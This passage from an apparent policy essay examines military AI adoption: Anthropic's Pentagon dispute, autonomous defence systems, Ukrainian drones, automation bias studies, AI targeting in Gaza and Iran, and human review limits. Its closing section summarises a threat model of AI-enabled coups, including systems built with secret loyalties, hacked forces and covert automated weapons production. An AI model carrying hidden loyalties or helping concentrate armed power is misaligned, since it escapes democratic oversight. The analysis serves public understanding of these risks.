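The Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by September, Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, now a Palantir system, had moved months earlier. Michael said users there preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had reason to make the switch sound easy, but its speed suggests that Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do.

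Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that the full set of penalties for its refusal, including the ban on doing business with defence contractors, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's orders blocked the broadest of these penalties, which prevented much of that loss.

Other suppliers could see the consequences of refusing. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, argues that the ruling has left contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. Anthropic argues more broadly in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic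 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

A company's refusal has more effect when the buyer has no other supplier. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and it now buys from several companies. Employees could still pressure their own firms, as many AI researchers said in 2019 that they would. Some at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But with several suppliers, employees would have to persuade more than one company to refuse.

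### Should elected governments set the limits?

Hegseth's main argument was that Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and can vote that president out, but have no such power over Amodei. Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, has similarly argued for leaving military policy to elected leaders.

A practical argument against company limits is that a military system may contain software from many firms, and commanders can't plan around a dozen different moral codes that might change with the next contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, backed the Pentagon in the litigation.

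Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company doesn't take over defence policy by refusing to supply something, any more than a truck maker does by declining to build mines. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Most Americans polled by ITIF in February thought companies should be allowed to set such limits.

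The strength of this argument depends on when the supplier refuses. A company that withdraws in the middle of a war, with its model built into systems that planners use every day, can do real damage even if it has a right to leave. But Anthropic had stated its limits from the start, and the Pentagon worked under them for about two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance.

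The argument that elected representatives should decide how much a machine may do also supports Congress better than it supports the Pentagon. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, not a law, so "all lawful uses" is less of a limit chosen by voters than it sounds. Congress could pass a law such as the one the Senate committee drafted. It would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used, while Anthropic's contract could restrict only Claude.

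## Does acceptance decide where militaries adopt autonomy?

The public, lawmakers and AI companies can try to limit how militaries use AI, but a military may also adopt or avoid autonomy for reasons unrelated to their approval. A navy may let a gun fire by itself because sailors can't react in time. An arms factory may buy robots because it can't find enough welders. Opinion could then correlate with adoption without having caused it.

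Four explanations could account for where autonomy has spread:

- People accept some uses more than others, and governments follow them.
- AI works better where data are good and the task is standardised.
- Combat favours weapons that react faster than people or keep working without a radio link.
- Autonomy saves money and staff.

All four explanations may be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. If disapproval is holding autonomous weapons back, a frightening war could change that within months, but if the obstacle is poor data, greater public support won't make the weapons work.

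| Explanation | Production | Target identification | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Unknown, since nobody has polled on it; early if support keeps rising with distance from killing | Before engagement | Last, and against missiles before people |
| Good data and standard tasks | Early, especially for parts that a factory makes in large numbers | Early for ships and radars, late for fighters who look like civilians | Only in narrow settings with few surprises |
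| Speed and lost radio links | No particular reason to automate | Early where targets move before analysts can find them | Early where seconds count or the enemy jams signals |
| Savings in money and staff | Early where skilled workers are scarce | Early where software can do the work of many analysts | Early where each weapon would otherwise need its own operator |

Factories are a poor place to test these explanations, because good data, scarce labour and probably acceptance all predict early automation there. The explanations differ most over firing. If acceptance decides what militaries automate, firing should come last, but if the pressure of combat decides, it could be among the first.

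### Why a factory suits AI better than a battlefield

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives the fullest version of the second explanation. Lindsay divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning automates prediction, which here means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. Robots can automate some of the action. People still have to supply reliable data and judge which outcomes are worth having.

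As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and both depend on institutions with shared standards, settled routines and agreed goals. Lindsay concludes that automation succeeds where an organisation has already made the task orderly. This suggests that automation will succeed in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, which resemble civilian office work, before it does in combat.

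Lindsay tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks suited to machine learning, and finds that war fails nearly all of them. The table applies the same conditions to two narrower jobs, forming a drone's metal panels with a robot and searching for enemy vehicles with a drone. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Condition | Robot forming a panel | Drone searching for vehicles |
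|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs and outputs | Yes, the design fixes the shape | Partly, since a tank may be a target, a wreck or a decoy |
| Many examples to learn from | Yes, each finished part adds one | Some, but the next war may look different |
| Clear goals and feedback | Yes, a scan measures the error | Often poor, because the drone destroys itself and nobody may check what it hit |
| Little need for background knowledge | Mostly | No, a truck may have a harmless reason to be there |
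| No need to explain the decision | Usually | No, commanders and courts may want reasons |
| Some tolerance for error | Yes, if an inspector catches it | Armies accept some errors, but not in every mission |
| Slow change | Yes, until engineers alter the design | No, the enemy adapts |
| No special dexterity | No, although the robot arms supply it | Mostly, for a flying drone |

A factory doesn't meet every condition, but its managers can rearrange the work to meet more of them. They can bolt down the fixtures, buy metal of uniform thickness and reject designs that the robots handle badly. An army can also create some order, for example by sending a drone only to a stretch of road that civilians have left, but it can't stop the enemy from trying to disrupt it.

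During the Vietnam War, an American unit called Task Force Alpha used automated sensors to detect enemy movement and direct air attacks. According to The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New*, the North Vietnamese learned how the sensors worked and fooled them with recordings of truck engines starting and with buckets of urine. At times the task force bombed a whole area because a single sensor had gone off. Pilots still released the bombs, but bad data had already corrupted the targeting process.

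Task Force Alpha also shows that Lindsay's explanation is better at predicting where automation will work than where a ministry will buy it. Defence officials regarded the automated battlefield with awe despite its failures, so poor data didn't stop them from paying for it. Lindsay's explanation for this is that armed services and contractors gain from overselling automation, while outsiders struggle to judge their claims.

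Lindsay's theory also risks becoming circular. If every successful system counts as proof that its task was orderly, no case could contradict the theory. A fair test would rate how orderly tasks are before anyone automates them. Lindsay was also writing in 2023, and AI has since become much better at long chains of reasoning and at using background knowledge, which weakens one of his eight objections. But an enemy can still change tactics to confuse a more capable model.

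Civilian manufacturers had standardised much of the work of cutting, forming and inspecting metal before defence companies added AI to it, so an arms maker can adopt their methods whether or not the public approves. If AI-run arms factories spread before autonomous weapons, that wouldn't show that people approve of the factories.

So far, autonomy has not spread through weapons production before reaching firing. The Pentagon's robotic drone cells and planned "software-defined" shipyard still depend on large numbers of workers, whereas some weapons have been able to fire by themselves for more than forty years.

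### Missile defence: when people are too slow

The radar-guided Phalanx gun has defended ships automatically for decades, and Israel's Iron Dome has a fully autonomous defensive mode, as Deptula notes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), an opinion piece against a ban, also cites the "auto-fire" modes of Patriot and of Aegis, a naval system of radars and missiles. In these modes, the machine selects and fires at incoming threats. People decide when to switch the mode on and can normally watch and stop it.

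Some arithmetic shows why navies gave up approving each shot. The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it is quite close. With heights in metres, a ship's radar can first see it at roughly this distance in kilometres:

distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile moving at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in about 92 seconds, and one moving at 900 metres per second in about 31. A gun that can reach only the last two kilometres would have about seven seconds to hit the slower missile and two to hit the faster one. An officer could switch the gun on in time, but couldn't usefully consider each shot.

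This rules out the simplest acceptance explanation, that militaries keep people in charge of firing because everyone objects most to handing it over. Acceptance could still explain why militaries automate guns that defend a crew against missiles, since few people would object to shooting at missiles or to self-defense. American policy exempts such guns from senior review for much the same reasons.

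But approval doesn't seem to have come first. Navies had used automatic guns for decades before political scientists began asking the public about autonomous weapons in 2013. Acceptance may have made the guns easy to keep, and the lack of an outcry surely helped, but navies wanted them because warning times were short.

Good data matter as well. An anti-ship missile is relatively easy to identify because it is fast, flies towards the ship and is unlike most other things in the sky. Even so, the Patriot air defence system has mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles. Armies kept using it, apparently because they judged these errors more tolerable than the missiles that a slower system would let through.

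The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan to shoot down ballistic missiles partly from space, never became an operational system, although the argument from speed was equally strong. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing. Lindsay recounts his argument that programmers couldn't know in advance how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. Ordinary military software became reliable because people repaired it in the field, with programmers even flying out to ships by helicopter, but a nuclear missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

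The initiative had other problems, including its cost and the end of the Cold War, so its failure doesn't prove Parnas right on every point. But comparing it with Phalanx suggests how two of the explanations fit together. A need for speed makes a military want autonomy, and the predictability of the task affects whether engineers can deliver it.

These precedents are weaker evidence about a drone that hunts for people in a town. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons are old and have real advantages, but argues that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI beyond the "more bounded" settings of earlier systems. The group wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions, and argues for this on grounds of military effectiveness. Settings have always widened as technology improved, as an advocate of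 faster adoption could point out, but a good record against missiles is not evidence that a weapon can accurately tell soldiers from civilians.

### Ukraine: when the radio link fails

Drone operators in Ukraine usually have more than a few seconds to act, but enemy jamming can break their link to the drone. This often happens near the target, where jammers protect the troops and the drone has dropped low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal. A drone that depends on its pilot until impact may then miss by a few metres.

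Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software for the final approach. The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then follows the marked shape from frame to frame and steers towards it, even after the pilot loses the video. Because the pilot chooses the target, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon.

Other systems are more autonomous. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker claimed that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Nobody had independently verified the claim when the American think tank CNAS published *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), but the paper judged that the necessary technology existed. The drones that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are a better-documented example.

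| System | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Selects incoming missiles and fires | Switch it on, watch and can stop it |
| Iron Dome in autonomous mode | Selects incoming threats and launches interceptors | Choose the mode and supervise |
| Drone with final-approach guidance | Follows a marked target and hits it | Find the target and mark it |
| Saker Scout, as its maker described it | Finds targets and attacks them | Launch it |
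| Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia | Searched for fuel canisters beyond their operators' control | Chose the type of target and launched them |

Poor communications made autonomy attractive to militaries well before the war in Ukraine. The United States fielded the autonomous Captor mine in 1979, according to the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. The mine waited on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. Radio waves travel badly through seawater, so an operator could not have approved each attack, even with plenty of time to decide.

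Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Nobody can jam the fibre, and the pilot sees the target until impact, but the spool adds weight and limits range, and the fibre can snag. If armies cared strongly about keeping a person in control, they might accept those drawbacks and avoid software that chooses targets. They seem to use whichever method works for the job, which suggests that they care mainly about the drone reaching its target.

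Final-approach guidance fits the other explanations too. Following one marked object for a few seconds is about the most orderly part of an attack, so Lindsay would expect militaries to automate it before searching. A person also still chooses the target, as most people would want. But jamming explains why militaries would automate the approach instead of leaving it to a trained pilot, which neither of the other explanations does.

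The nine-country survey of 2026 left out Ukraine and Russia, so nobody can properly test whether public opinion played a part there. Other countries provide a little evidence against a strong role for opinion. Turkey and South Korea were among the countries most opposed to autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll, yet a Turkish company makes the Kargu-2 attack drone and a South Korean company developed a robotic sentry gun for the border with North Korea. A United Nations panel described the Kargu-2 in 2021 as able to attack without a data link, although its maker says an operator stays in control. Both countries face serious military threats and have strong arms industries, which seem to have mattered more than public opinion.

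### Do decision-makers listen?

Public acceptance can shape adoption only if it affects the people who buy and use weapons. The best evidence that it could affect them comes from experiments about the use of force in general. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. The parliamentarians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected to suffer heavy political consequences for going against voters.

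Voters can also influence policy by choosing different politicians. In the same study, Israelis and Americans compared parties or candidates whose positions and personal characteristics varied at random. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

Similar effects have appeared among other decision-makers. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites experiments in which polling changed politicians' views on international issues and public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. Even policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons responded to what the public wanted.

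None of these experiments concerned autonomy, and they probably overstate how much public opinion would affect decisions about it. Participants received clear information about what the public thought of a dramatic decision. A defence ministry's choice of guidance software gets far less attention, and an update may change the software after the ministry has bought the drone. Officials who wanted to follow public opinion would also have trouble identifying it, because poll answers depend so much on the wording of the questions.

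At least one military programme has clearly responded to criticism. In February 2019 the US Army asked companies about technology for ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, which was meant to help vehicle crews find and engage targets faster. After press reports described AI-powered killing machines, the Army reworded its notice to stress that Directive 3000.09 still applied, as Defense One reported that March. The Army later changed "Automated" in the name to "Aided", but it continued developing the technology.

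Protests by AI workers and refusals by AI companies have had similarly limited effects. Google's exit from Project Maven and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did more to change who supplied the software than what the Pentagon could do with it.

No well-documented case shows public opposition stopping an autonomous weapon that a military badly wanted. But the record is bound to be incomplete, because if officials expected an outcry and never proposed a weapon, there would be no cancelled programme to find.

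Adoption can also shape opinion. Allison and colleagues note that a plurality of Democrats eventually backed President Joe Biden's decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, while most Republicans opposed it. Republicans are more supportive than Democrats on most questions of military AI, so some of those Democrats were probably following their president. Governments may likewise come to accept weapons they already own. Quillette observes that countries with Aegis and Patriot missile defences tend to think a ban on autonomous weapons premature. A broad ban could cover those systems, which may explain their position.

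### Have moral objections ever stopped a weapon?

Stephen Gerras and Andrew Hill, two professors at the US Army War College, think resistance will fail. They say the rise of "empowered" military AI, meaning systems that can make lethal decisions independently, is inevitable (Gerras and Hill, 2024). War Room, the college's online journal, gives the military argument in a discussion of their work: "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." Gerras and Hill don't dismiss the unease, which they trace partly to "primal human fears", but they think it is dangerous to assume that human intuition is superior.

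On this view, moral objections have rarely stopped a useful weapon, because each country fears that its rivals won't share them. Submarines are the strongest historical example. Between the world wars, the major naval powers agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. The rule made submarines far less useful, and the United States abandoned it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In a paper for the Army War College, Bell (2025) treats unrestricted submarine warfare, landmines and "signature" drone strikes as warnings that technology can erode ethical limits if nobody checks it. In signature strikes, operators attack people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are.

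The historical record is too mixed to call the adoption of new weapons inevitable. Allison and colleagues list bans or restrictions on exploding bullets, expanding bullets, chemical and biological weapons, landmines, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Some have held far better than others. Nearly every country has joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, but the United States has stayed out of those against landmines and cluster munitions.

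Part of the difference is how much a military gives up. Expanding bullets added little that an army couldn't achieve with ordinary ones, whereas a submarine that had to rescue its victims could hardly do its job. Attack drones that keep working under jamming look more like submarines. A ban on all of them would be hard to sustain in a war. Militaries would give up less under a ban on weapons that pick out people, if it still allowed those that hunt radars or missiles.

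The public can also reject a type of weapon for reasons beyond its effects. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues showed 1,046 Americans imaginary military strikes that varied at random in civilian deaths, effectiveness and weapon. Civilian deaths mattered most, but people also clearly preferred cyberattacks, followed in order by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a preferred weapon over one that was more effective or killed fewer civilians.

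The study didn't include autonomous weapons, so their place in that order is unknown. But in the 2022 drone experiment, a modest advantage in accuracy persuaded most people. This suggests that aversion to autonomous weapons is weaker than many people's aversion to chemical weapons, and probably too weak to hold back a military that could show good results.

According to War Room's (2024) editor's note on their final article, Gerras and Hill call for "robust and intelligent arms control measures" and changes in how the military buys technology. If they are right that the weapons are coming, opinion could still affect what those measures allow.

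### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*).

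The announcement came six months after the polls in which most Americans rejected weapons that decide alone to kill. Hegseth evidently saw no need for a blander name, whereas the Army had removed "Automated" from ATLAS. The contrast suggests that officials have become less worried about such wording. It doesn't show that the public has changed its mind, or that the command's weapons will choose their own targets, since many military drones still have a pilot.

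The Pentagon's own reasons for adopting autonomy are mostly about cost and numbers. Vincent reports that a memo of November 30 gives the command the mission of building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". An army wins that exchange when its weapons cost less than what they destroy or what the enemy spends to stop them. Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary in the previous administration, made a similar case in August 2023, when she promised autonomous systems that would be cheaper and "put fewer people in the line of fire".

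Cheap drones don't need autonomy if each has a pilot, but a military can save staff if one person can handle several. Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes and needs two minutes of an operator's attention. One operator could then manage up to ten drones, so 1,000 drones in the air would need 100 operators instead of 1,000. But if all ten drones found a target at once, nine would have to wait, and their targets might be gone before the operator got to them. A military that wants large swarms and few operators therefore has a reason to let the drones attack without waiting for an operator, even if nobody is jamming them.

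In early December 2026 the command was still a plan. Hegseth has given the work to a team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Vincent lists the deadlines in the memo:

- **December 4, 2026:** send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- **December 31, 2026:** consult Congress about the command's powers, including its power to buy equipment
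- **January 7, 2027:** nominate the first permanent commander
- **October 1, 2027:** reach initial operational capability.

Congress must authorise a new combatant command in law, so it could attach conditions, such as requiring human approval before a weapon fires. The Senate committee's draft defence bill already combines a similar command with rules for autonomous weapons. But under the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress fails to act.

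## Does human approval of each strike keep people in control if the other stages are automated?

Most groups seem ready to accept a compromise in which AI helps to make the weapons, sort the intelligence and propose the targets, but a person approves each strike before a weapon fires. Congress could require this approval of the new command. Most Americans polled on such a rule supported it, and many officers wanted a person to make the final decision. But approval protects people only if the reviewer can recognise a bad target and is willing to reject it.

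### How often do people follow a machine's bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as when an officer approves a strike on a bus that software has labelled a missile launcher. It can also lead a person to fail to act because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). For example, an officer might never ask whether a building is a school because nothing on the screen suggested it.

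Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, among 236 West Point cadets and 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave most of them advice, some of it wrong, and attributed it to an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could keep or change their first answer.

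In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. Those shares include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rate estimated by statistical model was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Cadets resisted bad advice fairly well, though it helped that they had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. An officer whose screen already shows a box around a suspected launcher sees the AI's answer before forming their own. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice.

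Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it makes officers easier to mislead if a ministry overstates how well it has tested its software.

People can also be too reluctant to trust a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

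Both groups in the experiment reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make this mistake far more common than automation bias, but the figure looks inflated. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

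Results from other experiments differ on which mistake is more likely. In the simulated drone strike described in UC Merced's *Study*, participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time, but after a robot gave them unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50% of the time. They had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and interviews suggested that they took the task seriously.

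*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting by testing a rebuilt military targeting interface on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence that participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. They were less averse, and assessed recommendations more thoughtfully, when the system explained them.

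The Israeli result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence about how they would behave on a long shift with hundreds of targets. People who know researchers are studying their judgement may also take more care than they would at work.

### What did people check in Gaza?

The Israeli military has used several digital tools in Gaza, including the Gospel, which lists buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by their suspected links to armed groups (Human Rights Watch, 2024). According to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, the Gospel could generate up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts used to find about 50 a year.

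In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published an account of how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used Lavender to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). The account contains the most serious claims about human review, which come from unnamed sources. The IDF rejected much of the story in a reply to the Guardian.

| Question | Unnamed sources | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
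| What was Lavender? | A system that listed up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
| What did people check? | Often only that the target was male | Analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| How long did they have? | About 20 seconds for each target early in the war | No time given |

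Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF mostly described its rules, while the sources described how they said officers acted in practice. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp".

The 20-second figure is in doubt. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting someone as a target.

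If that is right, the most important human decision was setting the threshold, which affected thousands of people at once. The sources put Lavender's accuracy at about 90%. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who didn't belong on it, though the military didn't necessarily attack everyone listed. Checking that a target was male would catch almost none of these errors, because it doesn't show whether he is a fighter.

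+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* accepts that Israel wasn't relying on fully autonomous weapons. It warns that generating targets quickly creates pressure to approve them quickly. That could happen even if no one is ordered to check less carefully.

### What did Maven propose in Iran?

The software's role in the American strikes on Iran is better documented, because officials have described it publicly. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that image-recognition models put a yellow box around a potential target. A user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, and order the strike.

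According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adding Anthropic's Claude also let commanders ask for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures cover only targets struck, so they don't show how many proposed targets people rejected.

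Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. In April he repeated that people were always in the loop.

Neither Cooper nor the White House appears to have published how long reviewers had for each target. The review time can't be calculated from the rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, because many people can review targets at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war.

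Targeting can become faster without giving people less time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On a ten-hour job, that is 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could keep those 18 minutes and still finish more than 30 times as fast. CSIS accordingly argues that the system can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement.

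Whether human approval keeps people in control depends on how a military uses the time that automation saves. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports former officials' view that the software used in Iran mostly did what its designers intended, but that people may have been unable to keep up. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control.

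### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, mostly children. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had once used the site, and American intelligence still treated it as a naval base.

Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the school strike. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise relies on unnamed sources who blamed people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Officials involved in an internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite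 images and staff cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

The accounts agree that the information about the site was out of date. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but that the people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note, partly because the relevant computer systems weren't connected. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance.

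More time would not necessarily have saved the school. A careful officer could have spent an hour checking Maven's recommendation against the intelligence file and found that they matched, because both contained the same error. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. The failure was closer to an error of omission than to the errors Kahn and colleagues measured, because nothing prompted the reviewers to look again.

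Lawfare argues that AI magnifies such old errors by letting each operator attack more targets. A wrong map that once led to one bad strike in a month could lead to several in a day. Human approval helps only if the reviewer has a source the software didn't use, or at least a reason to check whether the software's data are current.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Such software could well have detected the new walls in Minab if it compared recent images with old ones, but it would have approved the target again if it only checked the same outdated database.

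### How approval gets thinner without a change in the rule

Suppose an army has ten reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift, and every strike needs approval from one of them. If they take no breaks, together they have 10 × 8 × 60 = 4,800 minutes a day. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have 4.8 minutes to review each one. At 3,000 targets, they have 1.6 minutes.

An army doesn't need to review targets it can't attack, so the reviewers' workload also depends on how many weapons it has. The table assumes that each target takes one weapon and that reviewers approve everything they examine, stopping when the weapons run out.

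| Weapons available each day | Targets proposed each day | Targets to review | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 24 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 200 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.6 |

In this example, faster target identification and an automated factory together cut the time for review from 24 minutes to less than two, although the army still follows the same rule and can truthfully say that a person approves every strike. Faster identification alone doesn't reduce the time while weapons are scarce, and neither does an automated factory alone while targets are scarce.

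The number of mistakes can then grow faster than the number of strikes. Suppose that 5% of proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewers who have 4.8 minutes per target catch 80% of the wrong ones. If the system proposes 1,000 targets, 50 are wrong and reviewers approve ten of those. If it proposes 3,000, 150 are wrong, and reviewers who have only 1.6 minutes per target might catch half and approve the other 75. The army would attack about three times as many targets but make more than seven times as many mistakes. These error rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for Gaza or Iran.

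A short review may be enough for some targets. An officer might confirm in a minute that a radar is transmitting from an empty hillside, but reviewing a strike on a house with a suspected fighter inside could take hours. Average review time doesn't show this difference, so an army could meet a goal for the average by rushing the hard cases.

A military could also hire more reviewers, but giving each of 3,000 targets 24 minutes would take 150 of them, which would cancel much of the staff savings that made the software attractive. The alternative is to limit how many targets each reviewer may approve in a shift and accept fewer strikes, though American rules set no such limit.

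A military could test its reviewers by planting false targets among the software's recommendations and recording how many the reviewers catch. It could also publish how often they reject a recommendation. A very low rejection rate might mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking, and the planted targets would help show which. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

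### Can a small group seize power if it no longer needs workers?

Human approval of each strike does not control who acquires the weapons. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that automation could remove an older limit on armed power, the need for many people to cooperate in using force.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them may refuse. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. If AI systems that obeyed one person replaced all these people, that person would no longer have to win their support. A coup might need only a few such systems, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

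Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three of them require a state that has already deployed autonomous forces. A leader could give orders to systems built to obey only that leader, a developer could build secret loyalties into the systems, or an attacker could hack them. The fourth is to build up weapons quickly and in secret, which depends much more on factories than the other three do.

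Building an army has always been slow and hard to hide, partly because it takes so many workers. Davidson and colleagues argue that a group with exclusive access to very advanced AI could design and make weapons without human workers. A head of state might misuse government contracts to equip a personal guard. A company might openly build a large civilian industry of factories and robots, then switch it to making drones if the government tried to break the company up.

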